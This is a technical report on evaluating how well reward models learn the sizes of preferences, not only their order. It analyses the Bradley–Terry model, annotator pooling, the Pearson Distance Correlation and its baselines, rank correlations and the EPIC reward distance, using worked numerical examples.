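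In another version, a person pays to replace one commodity with a better one. A higher payment indicates a larger difference, but twice the payment need not mean twice the difference. The theorem is useful for reward models because a strength signal such as response time only has to put the differences in the right order. If a reward model's gaps have the wrong proportions, a rich enough set of comparisons will include some whose strengths the model ranks incorrectly. The four-item example shows that a small set may not include any.

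Kaufmann and colleagues rely on this theorem for their training method, which ranks comparisons by a strength signal. The method requires the signal to follow the true order of the differences, and it ranks comparisons only within a stratum, such as the comparisons by one annotator. This leaves a gap in the argument, because applying the theorem to each stratum separately fixes the ratios within it but does not establish a common unit across strata. Items that occur in several strata can link the units, as can the network's generalisation.

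Baccelli and Mongin criticise Suppes and Winet for axiomatising absolute differences when their larger programme required signed ones. The absolute version is convenient for testing reward models because the Pearson Distance Correlation also uses absolute differences. But these differences are the same for a utility function and its reverse, so Suppes and Winet need the separate ranking of items to determine which end of the scale is better.

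### An impossibility theorem

Whitfill and Slocum prove that purely ordinal data can't guarantee the right trade-offs between prompts. Each entry in their dataset contains a prompt, two answers and a label for which answer is better. Their Theorem 4.1 states that, however many entries there are, no algorithm picks a most preferred language model from the available ones for every possible set of language models and every possible preference between them. (A possible preference is one that satisfies the axioms of expected utility.)

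The proof needs only two prompts, one medical and one where only style is at stake. Two language models give the same answers to all other prompts, but the first is better on the medical prompt and the second is better on the style prompt. Two developers agree on which answer to each prompt is better, but not on how much better. One values the medical improvement at 100 and the stylistic one at 0.4, and so prefers the first model. The other values them at 0.1 and 0.4, and so prefers the second. Since the developers agree on every pair of answers, they produce identical datasets. An algorithm that receives identical data returns the same model, so one of the developers gets the model they consider worse.

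The labels in this proof are noiseless, so a developer who prefers an answer by 0.1 picks it as reliably as one who prefers it by 100, and asking again adds no information. If the developers chose according to Bradley–Terry, the one with a preference of 100 would pick the better medical answer practically every time, and the one with a preference of 0.1 only 52% of the time. With enough repetition their datasets would differ, and the proof would fail. The theorem therefore doesn't show that noisy choices lack information about size. Whitfill and Slocum make a separate case against relying on that information.

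The theorem also covers every possible preference, including ones in which the importance of a prompt is unrelated to its content. If preferences have more structure, even noiseless choices can reveal their sizes. For example, if a developer prefers an answer with the right dose of a drug and five spelling mistakes to one with the wrong dose and perfect spelling, then the developer considers the wrong dose worse than five spelling mistakes. If each kind of flaw is equally bad on every prompt, this comparison also holds when the wrong dose is in an answer to one prompt and the spelling mistakes are in an answer to another. A reward model that generalises across prompts relies on a looser version of this assumption, which may be wrong.

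Whitfill and Slocum prove a matching positive result for data in which people state how much money each improvement is worth to them. With such data for every prompt and every pair of answers, maximising the learned reward always selects a most preferred language model. This proof also assumes error-free labels, so the two theorems apply only under ideal conditions and don't show which format works better with real annotators.

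### Frequency and importance

Whitfill and Slocum argue against Bradley–Terry because choice frequencies don't measure the size of a preference. Suppose one improvement removes an obvious spelling error and another replaces dangerous medical advice with accurate information. People would choose the improved answer nearly 100% of the time in both cases, so a Bradley–Terry model would assign both improvements about the same reward gap.

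Davidson and Marschak raised this objection to their own definition long ago. People always choose six cents over five and always choose a large sum over nothing, so the definition would make the two differences equal, which Davidson and Marschak call "intuitively absurd". Their theory applies only to sets of options in which no choice is certain, and they had not worked out a version without this restriction.

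A defender of Bradley–Terry can reply that the example looks at each comparison in isolation. Suppose one answer to a medical question is clean, another has a spelling error and a third gives dangerous advice. If people choose the clean answer 99% of the time against either of the others, the model scores it 4.6 points above both and predicts an even split between the misspelled answer and the dangerous one. But people who compare those two directly will hardly ever choose the dangerous one. If they avoid it 99% of the time and the data contain equal numbers of all three comparisons, the best-fitting scores put the clean answer 3.9 points above the misspelled one and 7.8 points above the dangerous one. Adding answers of intermediate severity could widen the range of scores further.

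This reply works where answers with flaws of different importance are compared with each other. If the spelling error occurs on one prompt and the dangerous advice on another, with only two answers each, those comparisons don't show which flaw is worse. The reward model then has to generalize from other prompts.

The reply doesn't help when an important flaw is hard to see. Suppose 80% of annotators overlook a wrong dose and choose at random, while the other 20% always pick the correct answer. The correct answer wins 60% of the time, for a gap of 0.4. A spelling error that 95% of annotators vote against has a gap of 2.9. Suppose the annotators also state how much better their choice is. Those who notice the wrong dose say 100, and the random choices of the others cancel out, so the average is 20. If everyone rates the spelling error at 1, its average is 0.9. The stated strengths preserve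 information from the few attentive annotators that the votes mostly lose. This assumes that annotators can put consistent numbers on their preferences, which Whitfill and Slocum tried to check with their willingness-to-pay dataset.

### Annotators with different tastes

Whitfill and Slocum define the target as a single developer's preferences, so they don't have to combine different people's preferences. In practice, the labels come from many annotators, and standard training fits one score per answer to everyone's labels.

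Pooling annotators' choices distorts the learned sizes of preferences even if every annotator follows Bradley–Terry exactly. Suppose half of the annotators prefer a to b with a gap of 3 and half are indifferent. The first group chooses a in 95% of comparisons and the second in 50%, so the overall rate is 73% and the learned gap is 1.0, although the average gap is 1.5. If the second group instead prefers b with a gap of 3, the overall rate is 50% and the learned gap is 0, the same as if every annotator were indifferent.

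The order can change as well. Suppose 60% of annotators slightly prefer a, by 1 unit, and 40% strongly prefer b, by 10 units, and all of them choose without error. The learned gap is 0.4 in favour of a, although b is better by 3.4 units on average. Using this average as the standard assumes that different people's units are comparable, which is controversial. But when annotators choose without error, the reward model cannot take the stronger preferences into account.

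With three or more answers, the learned order can even contradict the majority. Assume that annotators compare every pair equally often and that the model can give each answer its own score. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to answer i's score to zero gives

Σⱼ σ(û(i) − û(j)) = Σⱼ P(i, j),

where σ is the logistic function, P(i, j) is the share of annotators who choose i over j, and both sums run over the other answers. The fitted model must match each answer's average win rate against the others. An answer with a higher average win rate therefore gets a higher score. Ranking options by this average is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count.

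Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers in the order a, b, c and 40% in the order b, c, a. They again choose without error.

| Comparison | Actual share | Fitted Bradley–Terry model |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 60% | 42% |
| a over c | 60% | 78% |
| b over c | 100% | 82% |

The average win rates are 60% for a, 70% for b and 20% for c, so b gets the highest score even though most annotators prefer a to b. The fitted scores are 1.24 for a, 1.55 for b and 0 for c. Without c in the dataset, a would lead b by 0.4. Adding c puts b ahead by 0.3, although no annotator has changed their mind about a and b. A developer who knew which group each annotator belonged to could fit separate scores for the two groups, but standard records of chosen and rejected answers don't include annotators' groups.

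## The Pearson Distance Correlation

Choices reveal the sizes of preferences only under some conditions. Measuring how much a particular reward model has learned about sizes requires a number that compares its gaps with the true ones. Kaufmann and colleagues propose the Pearson Distance Correlation (PDC), which they say "isolates cardinal utility learning from ordinal accuracy".

Let X and X′ be two items drawn independently from the same distribution. PDC is the Pearson correlation between the true absolute gap and the model's absolute gap:

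PDC(u, û) = Corr(|u(X) − u(X′)|, |û(X) − û(X′)|).

To estimate it, a researcher samples N pairs of items and computes the true gap gᵢ and the model's gap ĝᵢ for each pair, both without their signs. If m and m̂ are the averages of the two columns, the estimate is

Σ (gᵢ − m)(ĝᵢ − m̂) / √( Σ (gᵢ − m)² · Σ (ĝᵢ − m̂)² ).

PDC is defined only when both columns vary. If a model puts the same gap between the items of every test pair, the denominator is zero.

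### The five models

Items a to d have true utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 10, and they form six pairs. The table gives the absolute gap for each pair, followed by each model's accuracy and PDC.

| Pair | True gap | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| a, c | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| a, d | 10 | 20 | 3 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| b, c | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
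| b, d | 9 | 18 | 2 | 9 | 10 | 2 |
| c, d | 8 | 16 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| **Accuracy** | | 100% | 100% | 0% | 83% | 100% |
| **PDC** | | 1.00 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.98 | −0.08 |

Model E's column contains the same six numbers as the true column, but most are attached to the wrong pairs. Both columns average 31/6, or 5.17. For the pair a, b, the true gap is 4.17 below this average and the model's gap is 2.83 above it, so the product of these deviations is −11.8. The other five products are −12.1, 23.4, 17.4, −12.1 and −11.8, and the six add up to about −7.2. The squared deviations add up to 90.8 in each column, so the PDC is −7.2/90.8, or −0.08.

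Model E orders every pair correctly, but its gaps have practically no linear relation to the true ones. B and E, the two models whose scores led to the wrong choice in the coin-toss example, also have the lowest PDCs. Model C has the highest PDC even though it orders every pair incorrectly. If a developer trained a policy on C's scores, starting from 25% for each answer and with β = 2, the policy would give the best answer 0.3% of the time. A developer who looked only at PDC could pick a model that gives the worst answers the highest scores, so Kaufmann and colleagues present PDC as a complement to accuracy.

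The table uses only pairs of different items, which matters because there are only four items. Two independent draws would pick the same item a quarter of the time, adding pairs with a gap of zero in both columns. Counting those pairs would raise model E's PDC from −0.08 to 0.25. In a large test set, such repeats are rare enough to ignore.

PDC is a case of the Mantel coefficient when it is computed over all pairs from a fixed set of items. Ecologists use the Mantel coefficient to compare, for example, genetic and geographical distances between species. Two other related measures have names similar to PDC. *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances* (Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov, 2008) introduced the "distance correlation", which also starts from distances between items but is zero only if the two variables are independent. The "Pearson distance" in *Quantifying Differences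 in Reward Functions* (2020) turns a correlation between two reward functions into a distance between them, so a low value means that they agree.

### Four properties

Kaufmann and colleagues designed PDC to have four properties. The first is affine invariance, which means that a positive affine transformation of the scores doesn't change PDC. The added constant cancels in every gap, and the multiplier doesn't affect a Pearson correlation. Such a transformation doesn't change choices between gambles either, so a measure of preference strength needn't penalise it. But the scale still matters in training if β stays fixed, as it did for model A's doubled scores, and that model's PDC of 1 doesn't reflect this.

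Distance sensitivity means that PDC rises as the model's gaps get closer to the true ones. The paper measures closeness by how well a straight line fits the two columns. The square of PDC is the share of the variation in the model's gaps that the line explains, which is 35% for model B. A model can rank all the gaps correctly and still have a PDC below 1 because their proportions are wrong. The reduction may be small, though, as PDC is 0.97 between Suppes and Zinnes's two sets of values (1, 2, 4, 8 and 1, 2, 5, 15).

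Third, PDC has a known baseline and scale. It is 1 if the model's gaps are an increasing linear function of the true gaps, −1 if they are a decreasing one, and 0 if the two are uncorrelated. Kaufmann and colleagues prove that PDC is 0 whenever the sizes of the model's gaps are statistically independent of the true sizes, even if every sign is right. They conclude that a PDC significantly above 0 implies "non-trivial learning of utility difference magnitudes", and use this to argue that reward models learn sizes as a by-product of ordinary Bradley–Terry training.

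The paper has two versions of ordinal independence. The formal version, in the appendix, is that two models with the same absolute gaps have the same PDC, whatever the signs of those gaps. This follows directly from taking absolute values. The version in the main text is that the baseline for a model with no knowledge of distances doesn't depend on the model's accuracy. This is a stronger claim because it requires that a model can order items well while its gaps remain unrelated to the true ones.

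### Calibration error and the shuffling test

Kaufmann and colleagues compare PDC with calibration error to explain why a new measure might be useful. Calibration error is the average absolute difference between a model's predicted choice probabilities and the true ones. If people choose a over b 73% of the time and the model predicts 88%, that pair contributes an error of 15 percentage points.

Someone who knows the true utilities can compute these probabilities directly. With real choices, researchers usually sort comparisons into bins by predicted probability and check how often the predictions in each bin come true. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) does this for reward models, comparing the accuracy in each bin with the accuracy that the Bradley–Terry formula predicts from the score gaps. Binning can hide errors that cancel out. For example, the network that did not distinguish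 trivial errors from serious ones predicted 77.5% for both, when the true rates were 60% and 95%. Its binned calibration error is zero because 77.5% of all the choices go as predicted, but each pair's prediction is off by 17.5 percentage points from the true probability.

Even the exact version mixes order and size. Suppose people choose among the four items by the Bradley–Terry formula, using the true utilities. The average calibration errors over the six pairs are then:

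| | Accuracy | PDC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Model B | 100% | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| Model C | 0% | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Model D | 83% | 0.98 | 0.13 |
| Model E | 100% | −0.08 | 0.13 |

Model A's calibration error comes only from doubling the scale. Model B has about the same error, but it gets the scale right for small gaps and shrinks the large ones. Models D and E are also tied, although D's main fault is one swapped pair and E's is that its gaps are in the wrong places. Calibration error also gives little weight to the difference between a gap of 3 and a gap of 10, because both correspond to choice probabilities above 95%.

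Kaufmann and colleagues ran a larger test on 1,000 items with normally distributed utilities. They started from perfect predictions (û = u) and damaged them in two ways. They flipped the sign of the predicted difference for a growing share of the pairs, which destroys order, and shuffled the absolute sizes of the predicted differences among a growing share of the pairs, which destroys information about distance. They repeated the test with all utilities doubled and increased by 5.

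Flipping any number of signs left PDC at its maximum, as long as the sizes stayed the same. PDC fell steadily as more sizes were shuffled, ending near 0 when all of them were. It was nearly identical for the original and rescaled utilities. Calibration error grew with both flipping and shuffling, and it changed when the utilities were rescaled.

This outcome was predictable from the formula. PDC uses only absolute values, so flipping a sign can't change it. If a share s of the sizes is shuffled at random, those pairs contribute nothing to the covariance on average and the rest contribute as before, so PDC is about 1 − s. The test confirms that the formula behaves as designed when the two kinds of damage are separate, but they aren't separate in an actual reward model.

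### What order alone implies about sizes

A reward model gives each item one score, and each gap is the difference between two scores, so for any three items the largest gap must equal the sum of the other two. Shuffling can break this rule. For example, it might leave a gap of 10 between a and b but gaps of 1 between each of them and c, which no set of scores can produce. Flipping signs pair by pair has the same problem, since it can put b above a, c above b and a above c.

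Because of this restriction, when three or more items have different utilities, a reward model has a PDC of exactly 1 over all pairs only if its scores are the true utilities shifted and rescaled, or a mirror image of them. Its accuracy is 100% in the first case and 0% in the second. The shuffling test produces a PDC of 1 with half the signs wrong, which a real reward model cannot do over the same pairs.

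The restriction also undermines the baseline of 0. The calculations in the rest of this subsection are this report's own, not Kaufmann and colleagues'.

Suppose the true utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a model gives a score of 1 to every item above one half and 0 to every other item. It has no information about distances except which half an item is in. Its PDC follows in four steps:

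- The true gap between two random items is 1/3 on average, and its average square is 1/6. Its variance is 1/6 − 1/9 = 1/18, so its standard deviation is 0.236.
- Two random items fall in different halves half of the time. The model's gap is therefore 1 or 0 with equal probability, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5.
- Items in different halves lie 3/4 and 1/4 of the way up on average, so their average true gap is 1/2. The average product of the two gaps is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and the covariance is 1/4 − (1/3 × 1/2) = 1/12.
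- PDC is (1/12) / (0.236 × 0.5), or about 0.71.

This model has many ties, but adding a millionth of the true utility to each score puts all the tied items in the correct order. The accuracy is then 100% and the PDC is still 0.71, although the score gaps within each half are practically zero.

With evenly spread utilities, a correctly ordered model can have a PDC near 0, but only if its scores are extreme. If the model's one large step is at 0.9 instead of 0.5, PDC is 0.33, and at 0.99 it is 0.10. Any correctly ordered set of scores is a combination of such steps. The score gaps created by each step have a positive covariance with the true gaps, because items on opposite sides of the step are 1/2 apart on average, while two random items are only 1/3 apart. Every correctly ordered model therefore has a positive PDC. The same argument works for normally and exponentially distributed utilities.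 It can fail for very skewed ones, such as the four items in the running example, where model E has the right order but a PDC slightly below 0.

Kaufmann and colleagues' theorem about the baseline remains correct, but it assumes that the model's sizes are independent of the true sizes. A model that orders items well over the whole test distribution often can't meet this condition, so a positive PDC doesn't by itself show that a model has learned more than order. If one model has higher accuracy and PDC than another, some of the gain in PDC may come from better ordering.

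A fairer comparison would use each model's own ranking. One can replace the model's scores with their ranks (1 for the lowest item, 2 for the next, and so on) and compute PDC again. This keeps the model's order, including its mistakes, but discards the sizes of its preferences. If the original scores have a clearly higher PDC than the ranks, the sizes contain useful information.

| | PDC of the scores | PDC of the ranks |
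|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Model B | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Model C | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Model D | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| Model E | −0.08 | 0.59 |

Model B's scores are already evenly spaced, so its 0.59 is entirely due to their order. Model E would do better if only the order of its scores were used.

How much room there is above this baseline depends on the test items. For a perfectly ordered model and a large number of items, the PDC of the ranks is the average true gap divided by √2 times the standard deviation of the true gaps. Four distributions of true utilities give these values:

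| Distribution of true utilities | PDC of perfect ranks |
|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.00 |
| Normal | 0.94 |
| Exponential | 0.71 |
| Log-normal (standard deviation of the logarithm = 1) | 0.48 |

With uniform utilities, evenly spaced ranks already have the right proportions, so a model with perfect sizes can't do any better. With normal utilities, like those in the shuffling test, a model with perfect sizes can improve on evenly spaced ranks in the correct order by only 0.06. A test of sizes is much more sensitive if a few items are far better or far worse than the rest. Even spacing is also just one way to turn an order into scores. A model that beats it has sizes closer to the truth than evenly spaced ones, but they may still be wrong.

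PDC can also be positive when the order is no better than chance. *Measures of dependence between random vectors and tests of independence. Literature review* (2013) reports that the Mantel coefficient has a known weakness in that it can be nonzero when the covariance between the two sets of variables is 0. For example, if utilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a model scores each item by its distance from one half, the best and worst items both get high scores. The accuracy is 50% and the ordinary correlation between scores and utilities is 0, but PDC is 0.25.

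Ecologists assess the Mantel coefficient with a permutation test. *Dismantling the Mantel tests* (2011) describes shuffling the items many times, recomputing all distances after each shuffle, and counting how often the coefficient is as large as the observed one. Shuffling items, unlike Kaufmann and colleagues' shuffling of gaps, always leaves distances that a single set of scores could produce. But it destroys the model's order as well as the sizes of its preferences, so a good ranking alone can produce a significant result. This test therefore doesn't replace the comparison with ranks.

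### Which pairs to test

The definition uses two items drawn at random. In RLHF an item is a prompt together with an answer, so two random items nearly always have different prompts. Ordinary preference data don't determine the reward offset between prompts, so many of the reward gaps between such items are meaningless.

Suppose two answers to one prompt are worth 0 and 1, and two answers to another are worth 0 and 4. A reward model scores the first two 0 and 1 and the other two 20 and 24. The gap within each prompt is correct, and by Whitfill and Slocum's result the extra 20 points don't affect any choice between language models. But PDC over all six pairs is 0.04, because the extra 20 points dominate the four gaps between prompts.

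For language models, it therefore makes more sense to compare only answers to the same prompt and then pool the gaps from all prompts into one correlation. Averaging separate PDCs for each prompt would miss errors in the relative importance of prompts. In the example with one medical prompt and two prompts about style, the true gaps are 100, 0.2 and 0.2, and the reward model's gaps are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. The reward model's pooled PDC is −1, although its accuracy is 100%.

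This example also shows that the baseline depends on the choice of pairs. If each prompt has only two answers, a reward model can put any gap between them without affecting the gaps on other prompts. A model that orders every pair correctly could then have gaps that are independent of the true ones, so a baseline of 0 is reasonable. The comparison with ranks doesn't work here because the two ranks on every prompt differ by 1. With many answers per prompt, order is again informative about distance, and ranking the answers within each prompt gives a useful baseline.

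Having only two answers per prompt also creates a problem because a Pearson correlation ignores a constant added to one column. If the true gaps on three prompts are 1, 2 and 3 and the model's are 11, 12 and 13, PDC is 1, even though the largest true gap is three times the smallest and the model's largest is only about 1.2 times its smallest. With three or more answers per prompt, the model can't add the same amount to every gap, because the gap between the best and worst answers must equal the sum of the gaps between them. Kaufmann and colleagues remark that shifting distances is not meaningful because they are anchored at zero, but the correlation doesn't enforce this anchor when the pairs have no items in common. A researcher could check for a shift by plotting the model's gaps against the true ones and seeing whether the fitted line passes close to zero.

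### Sampling error and outliers

For normally distributed data, the standard error of a correlation r from n independent pairs is about (1 − r²)/√(n − 1). If the true PDC is 0.5, a test on 200 pairs has a standard error of about 0.05, so most estimates would fall between 0.4 and 0.6. Halving that error requires about 800 pairs. Absolute gaps are not normally distributed, so the formula gives only a rough guide here. Kaufmann and colleagues use 200 test examples in each simulated trial and average 100 trials, which would reduce the standard error to about 0.005. They note that the estimate is generally biased in finite samples but approaches the true value as the sample grows.

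The formula assumes independent pairs, so using every pair from a small set of items makes the sample look larger than it is. Twenty-one items form 210 pairs, but each item appears in 20 of them, so one badly scored item distorts 20 gaps. It is safer to estimate the uncertainty by resampling items, or whole prompts if the test uses several answers to each.

Extreme items also make the PDC unstable. If a model gives a, b and c a score of 0 and d a score of 10, its PDC in the running example is 0.99, slightly above model D's. The model has learned only that d is much better than the rest. If d really is worth that much, this may be the most important thing to learn. But we can't tell from this PDC how the model would do on a test set without such an item, and its PDC is undefined over a, b and c alone.

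*Evaluating the Examiner* (Vallejo, Baldwin and Frermann, 2022) reports a similar problem with using Pearson correlations to validate measures of text similarity. It found that the correlations could mislead and recommends taking outliers and the distribution of scores into account. For PDC, one can report the value with and without the most extreme items. This check matters most for skewed utilities, which also leave the most room above the baseline for order.

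### A substitute for the true utilities

Since nobody has the true utilities of real annotators, Kaufmann and colleagues suggest a substitute that can be used when the dataset is large. A researcher trains a Bradley–Terry model on all the data and treats its scores as the true utilities, then trains other models on smaller subsets and computes the PDC between their scores and those of the full-data model. They argue that Bradley–Terry utilities are unique up to an added constant, so with enough data the learned gaps should approach the true ones. They intend this method for developing new training methods. Anyone who only needs a good reward model would do better to use the one trained on all the data.

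The procedure is circular if the question is whether choices teach a reward model the right preference sizes, because it assumes that a model trained on choices already has them. More data doesn't remove errors that come from the choices or from the Bradley–Terry model. If most annotators overlook a wrong dose, the reference model will understate how bad it is, and so will the models trained on parts of the same data. If the reference model and a model trained on a subset both fail to distinguish trivial errors from serious ones, they will agree and both be wrong. The subsets are also part of the full dataset, so the models are trained on some of the same accidental choices.

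The substitute can penalise a model for being more accurate than the reference. Suppose the reference model compresses large gaps and so has learned the same scores as model B (0, 1, 2 and 3). Against this reference, model B has a PDC of 1. Model A, whose gaps have the true proportions, has a PDC of 0.59, and so does model E, whose large gap is in the wrong place. A method that learns preference sizes from response times or annotators' agreement could also get a lower PDC when it corrects an error in the reference.

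The substitute measures how closely a model trained on less data reproduces the reward gaps of a model trained on more. This is useful for comparing how efficiently two methods use their data, provided that the gaps of the model trained on more data are already trustworthy. Showing that they are requires evidence other than the preference choices.

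## Other measures and what each one mixes together

PDC compares absolute gaps and leaves the order of the items to a separate test. Most other measures combine order and size in one number, and some are also affected by the unit of the scores. A developer who sees a poor value then can't tell whether the reward model put some pairs in the wrong order, distorted the scale or used a different unit.

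The table illustrates these mixtures by comparing the five models from the running example with the true utilities. Items a to d have true utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 10. Model A doubles and shifts these utilities, B spaces the items evenly, C reverses the scale, D swaps a and b, and E puts the one large gap at the bottom. The table uses five correlations, which the next three subsections explain.

| | Scores | Winner-minus-loser gaps | Absolute gaps (PDC) | Ranks of scores | Ranks of absolute gaps |
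|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Model B | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Model C | −1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| Model D | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Model E | 0.61 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

### Correlation of scores

The simplest measure is Pearson's correlation between the true utilities and the model's scores. It may seem that a correlation of gaps would be a different test, but it isn't as long as the gaps keep their signs. Let X and X′ be two independent draws from the same distribution. The cross terms vanish because the draws are independent, so

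Cov(u(X) − u(X′), û(X) − û(X′)) = 2 · Cov(u(X), û(X)).

The variance of each gap is likewise twice the variance of the scores. The factors of 2 cancel, which leaves

Corr(u(X) − u(X′), û(X) − û(X′)) = Corr(u(X), û(X)).

Taking absolute values is therefore the step that distinguishes PDC from earlier correlation measures for reward functions, as Kaufmann and colleagues note.

Taking absolute values also affects the correlation for models that get every sign right. Signed gaps average zero because each pair can be taken in either order. Absolute gaps have a positive average, which Pearson's formula subtracts. For model B, the products of the true gaps and the model's gaps add up to 62, the squared true gaps to 251, and the model's squared gaps to 20. Without subtracting averages, this gives 62/√(251 × 20), or 0.88, which is the correlation of the scores. Subtracting the averages first gives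 the PDC, 0.59.

The correlation of scores thus gives a model more credit than PDC does for order alone, which leaves less of the scale for measuring whether the sizes are right. If the true utilities follow an exponential distribution, evenly spaced scores in the right order have a score correlation of 0.87 and a PDC of 0.71. For the log-normal distribution in the previous section, the values are 0.69 and 0.48.

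But the subtraction also prevents PDC from detecting a constant added to every gap. In the earlier example, with gaps of 11, 12 and 13 in place of 1, 2 and 3, the formula without the subtraction gives 0.95 instead of 1, so the error lowers the score only slightly.

### Gaps between winner and loser

For real answers, a researcher can subtract the model's score for the rejected answer from its score for the answer the annotator preferred, then correlate this gap with a strength signal. The gap is positive when the preferred answer scores higher and negative when it scores lower. The table uses the true order to pick the preferred answer and the true gap as the strength signal. Models A, B and E get the same values as for PDC because they order every pair correctly. Model C drops from 1 to −1.

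If the gap keeps its sign, a reward model can get a positive correlation with strength just by picking the right answer more often when the preference is strong. Keeping the sign still seems sensible, since a large gap in the wrong direction is worse than a small one. Suppose half of the comparisons have a strength of 1 and half a strength of 3, and a reward model puts a gap of exactly 1 between the answers in every comparison. The size of its gaps then contains no information about strength. If it picks the right answer for 60% of the slight preferences and 95% of the strong ones, the average winner-minus-loser gap is 0.2 for the slight preferences and 0.9 for the strong ones, and the signed gap's correlation with strength is 0.42.

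Reward models tend to do better on clear comparisons, so this is the pattern to expect. If the gap sizes varied slightly at random, this model's PDC would be 0.

Some benchmarks report a cruder measure, the average of the winner-minus-loser gaps. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* reports that RewardBench's developers began to log the average scores of chosen and rejected answers and the margin between them, because noise more easily changes which answer a model scores higher when the two averages are close. This margin depends on the unit. It is 10.3 for model A and 5.2 for the true utilities, although both rank the items identically. The average also doesn't show which pairs have the large gaps, so model E can have the same margin as the true utilities, 5.2.

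### Rank correlations

Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients test only the order when applied to scores, so models A, B and E all get a 1. When applied to absolute gaps, they test sizes, because they depend on whether the model's gaps are larger where the true gaps are larger. By Suppes and Winet's theorem, the order of the gaps is enough to determine their relative sizes if the set of items is rich enough.

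A model still gets credit here for ordering the items correctly. Four items have six gaps, which form 15 pairs. In nine of these pairs, one gap contains the other, as the gap from a to d contains the one from b to c. Any model that orders the items correctly gets these nine right. Only the other six pairs test the sizes, and model E gets four of them the wrong way round (in the remaining two, either the true gaps or the model's gaps are equal), yet its coefficient is 0.40. Model B's scores are equivalent to ranks, so its coefficient of 0.78 is the baseline for order alone. A researcher can remove this credit by comparing only gaps that don't contain one another, which is always true of gaps from different prompts.

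Rank measures in benchmarks usually concern the order of answers or of language models. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models adapt to different preferences, uses the familiar pairwise accuracy and two other metrics. Best-of-N accuracy requires the preferred answer to outscore every alternative, and ranking consistency checks whether the ranking stays the same when the prompt is paraphrased. Applying the same strictly increasing function to all of a model's scores would leave all three metrics unchanged.

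LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* reports both accuracy and Spearman's correlation and finds that they appear to measure different things. It suggests that accuracy may suit ranking individual responses, as in training, while Spearman's correlation may suit ranking whole language models. The size of score gaps can indirectly affect a ranking of language models if each model's place depends on its average score over many prompts, because one very large gap can outweigh many small ones.

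### Distances between reward functions

Researchers in reinforcement learning faced a similar problem with rewards for sequences of actions. They usually tested a learned reward by training a policy on it and observing how the policy behaved. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* argues that a bad result may come from the training rather than the reward. A good result can also hide an error in the reward. If a user prefers A to B to C but the system has learned the order A, C, B, the policy still chooses A, and the mistake only appears when A is unavailable.

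The paper proposes the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which compares two reward functions directly. Each function gives a number R(s, a, s′) for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. Two reward functions can look very different and still favour the same behaviour because of potential shaping, which assigns a potential Φ to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of each step. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Over a run of T steps, the discounted additions sum to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The first term fades as the run gets longer, and the second depends only on the starting state, so no choice of actions affects it.

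EPIC first removes any shaping by replacing each reward with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where the average runs over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. It then computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two sets of adjusted rewards, over a chosen distribution of steps, and turns it into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for a correlation of 1, about 0.71 for a correlation of 0 and 1 for a correlation of −1.

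For example, a program moves between a hall and a kitchen and gets 1 point for each step that ends in the kitchen. A designer adds shaping with a potential of 0 for the hall and 4 for the kitchen, and γ is 0.5.

| Step | Original reward | With shaping | Either one after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall to hall | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Hall to kitchen | 1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Kitchen to hall | 0 | −4 | −0.5 |
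| Kitchen to kitchen | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |

The shaped rewards average 1.5 for steps from the hall, −2.5 for steps from the kitchen and −0.5 overall. For the step from hall to kitchen, the formula gives 3 + 0.5 × (−2.5) − 1.5 − 0.5 × (−0.5), which equals 0.5. The two reward functions have a correlation of 0.6 and a distance of 0.45 before the adjustment, and a distance of 0 after it.

EPIC does respond to sizes. The paper compares two reward functions for a small grid, called Path and Cliff. Both lead to the same best route if every move succeeds, but if the program may slip, the best policy under Cliff takes a detour that loses 1 point to avoid the risk of a fall that loses 4. The EPIC distance between them is 0.27. But EPIC also rises when the learned reward gets the order wrong, so the distance alone doesn't show whether the order or the sizes are wrong. If we treat each score in the running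 example as an adjusted reward, the distance is 0.25 for model B, 0.44 for E, 0.09 for D and 1 for C.

The main theoretical attraction of EPIC is a bound on regret, the true return that a developer loses by using the best policy for the learned reward R_B instead of the best policy for the true reward R_A. With a finite number of states and actions, the regret is at most

16 · K · ‖R_A‖₂ · D / (1 − γ),

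where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R_A‖₂ is the overall size of the true rewards, and K is large if the two policies often take steps that are rare in the test distribution. The bound guarantees that regret vanishes as the distance goes to 0, but it is loose. Suppose every true reward is 1 or −1 and γ is 0.99. Discounted returns then lie between −100 and 100, so regret can't exceed 200 anyway. Even with K at its minimum of 1, the bound is below 200 only if D is below 0.125, which takes a correlation of about 0.97. With K = 10, it takes a correlation of 0.9997.

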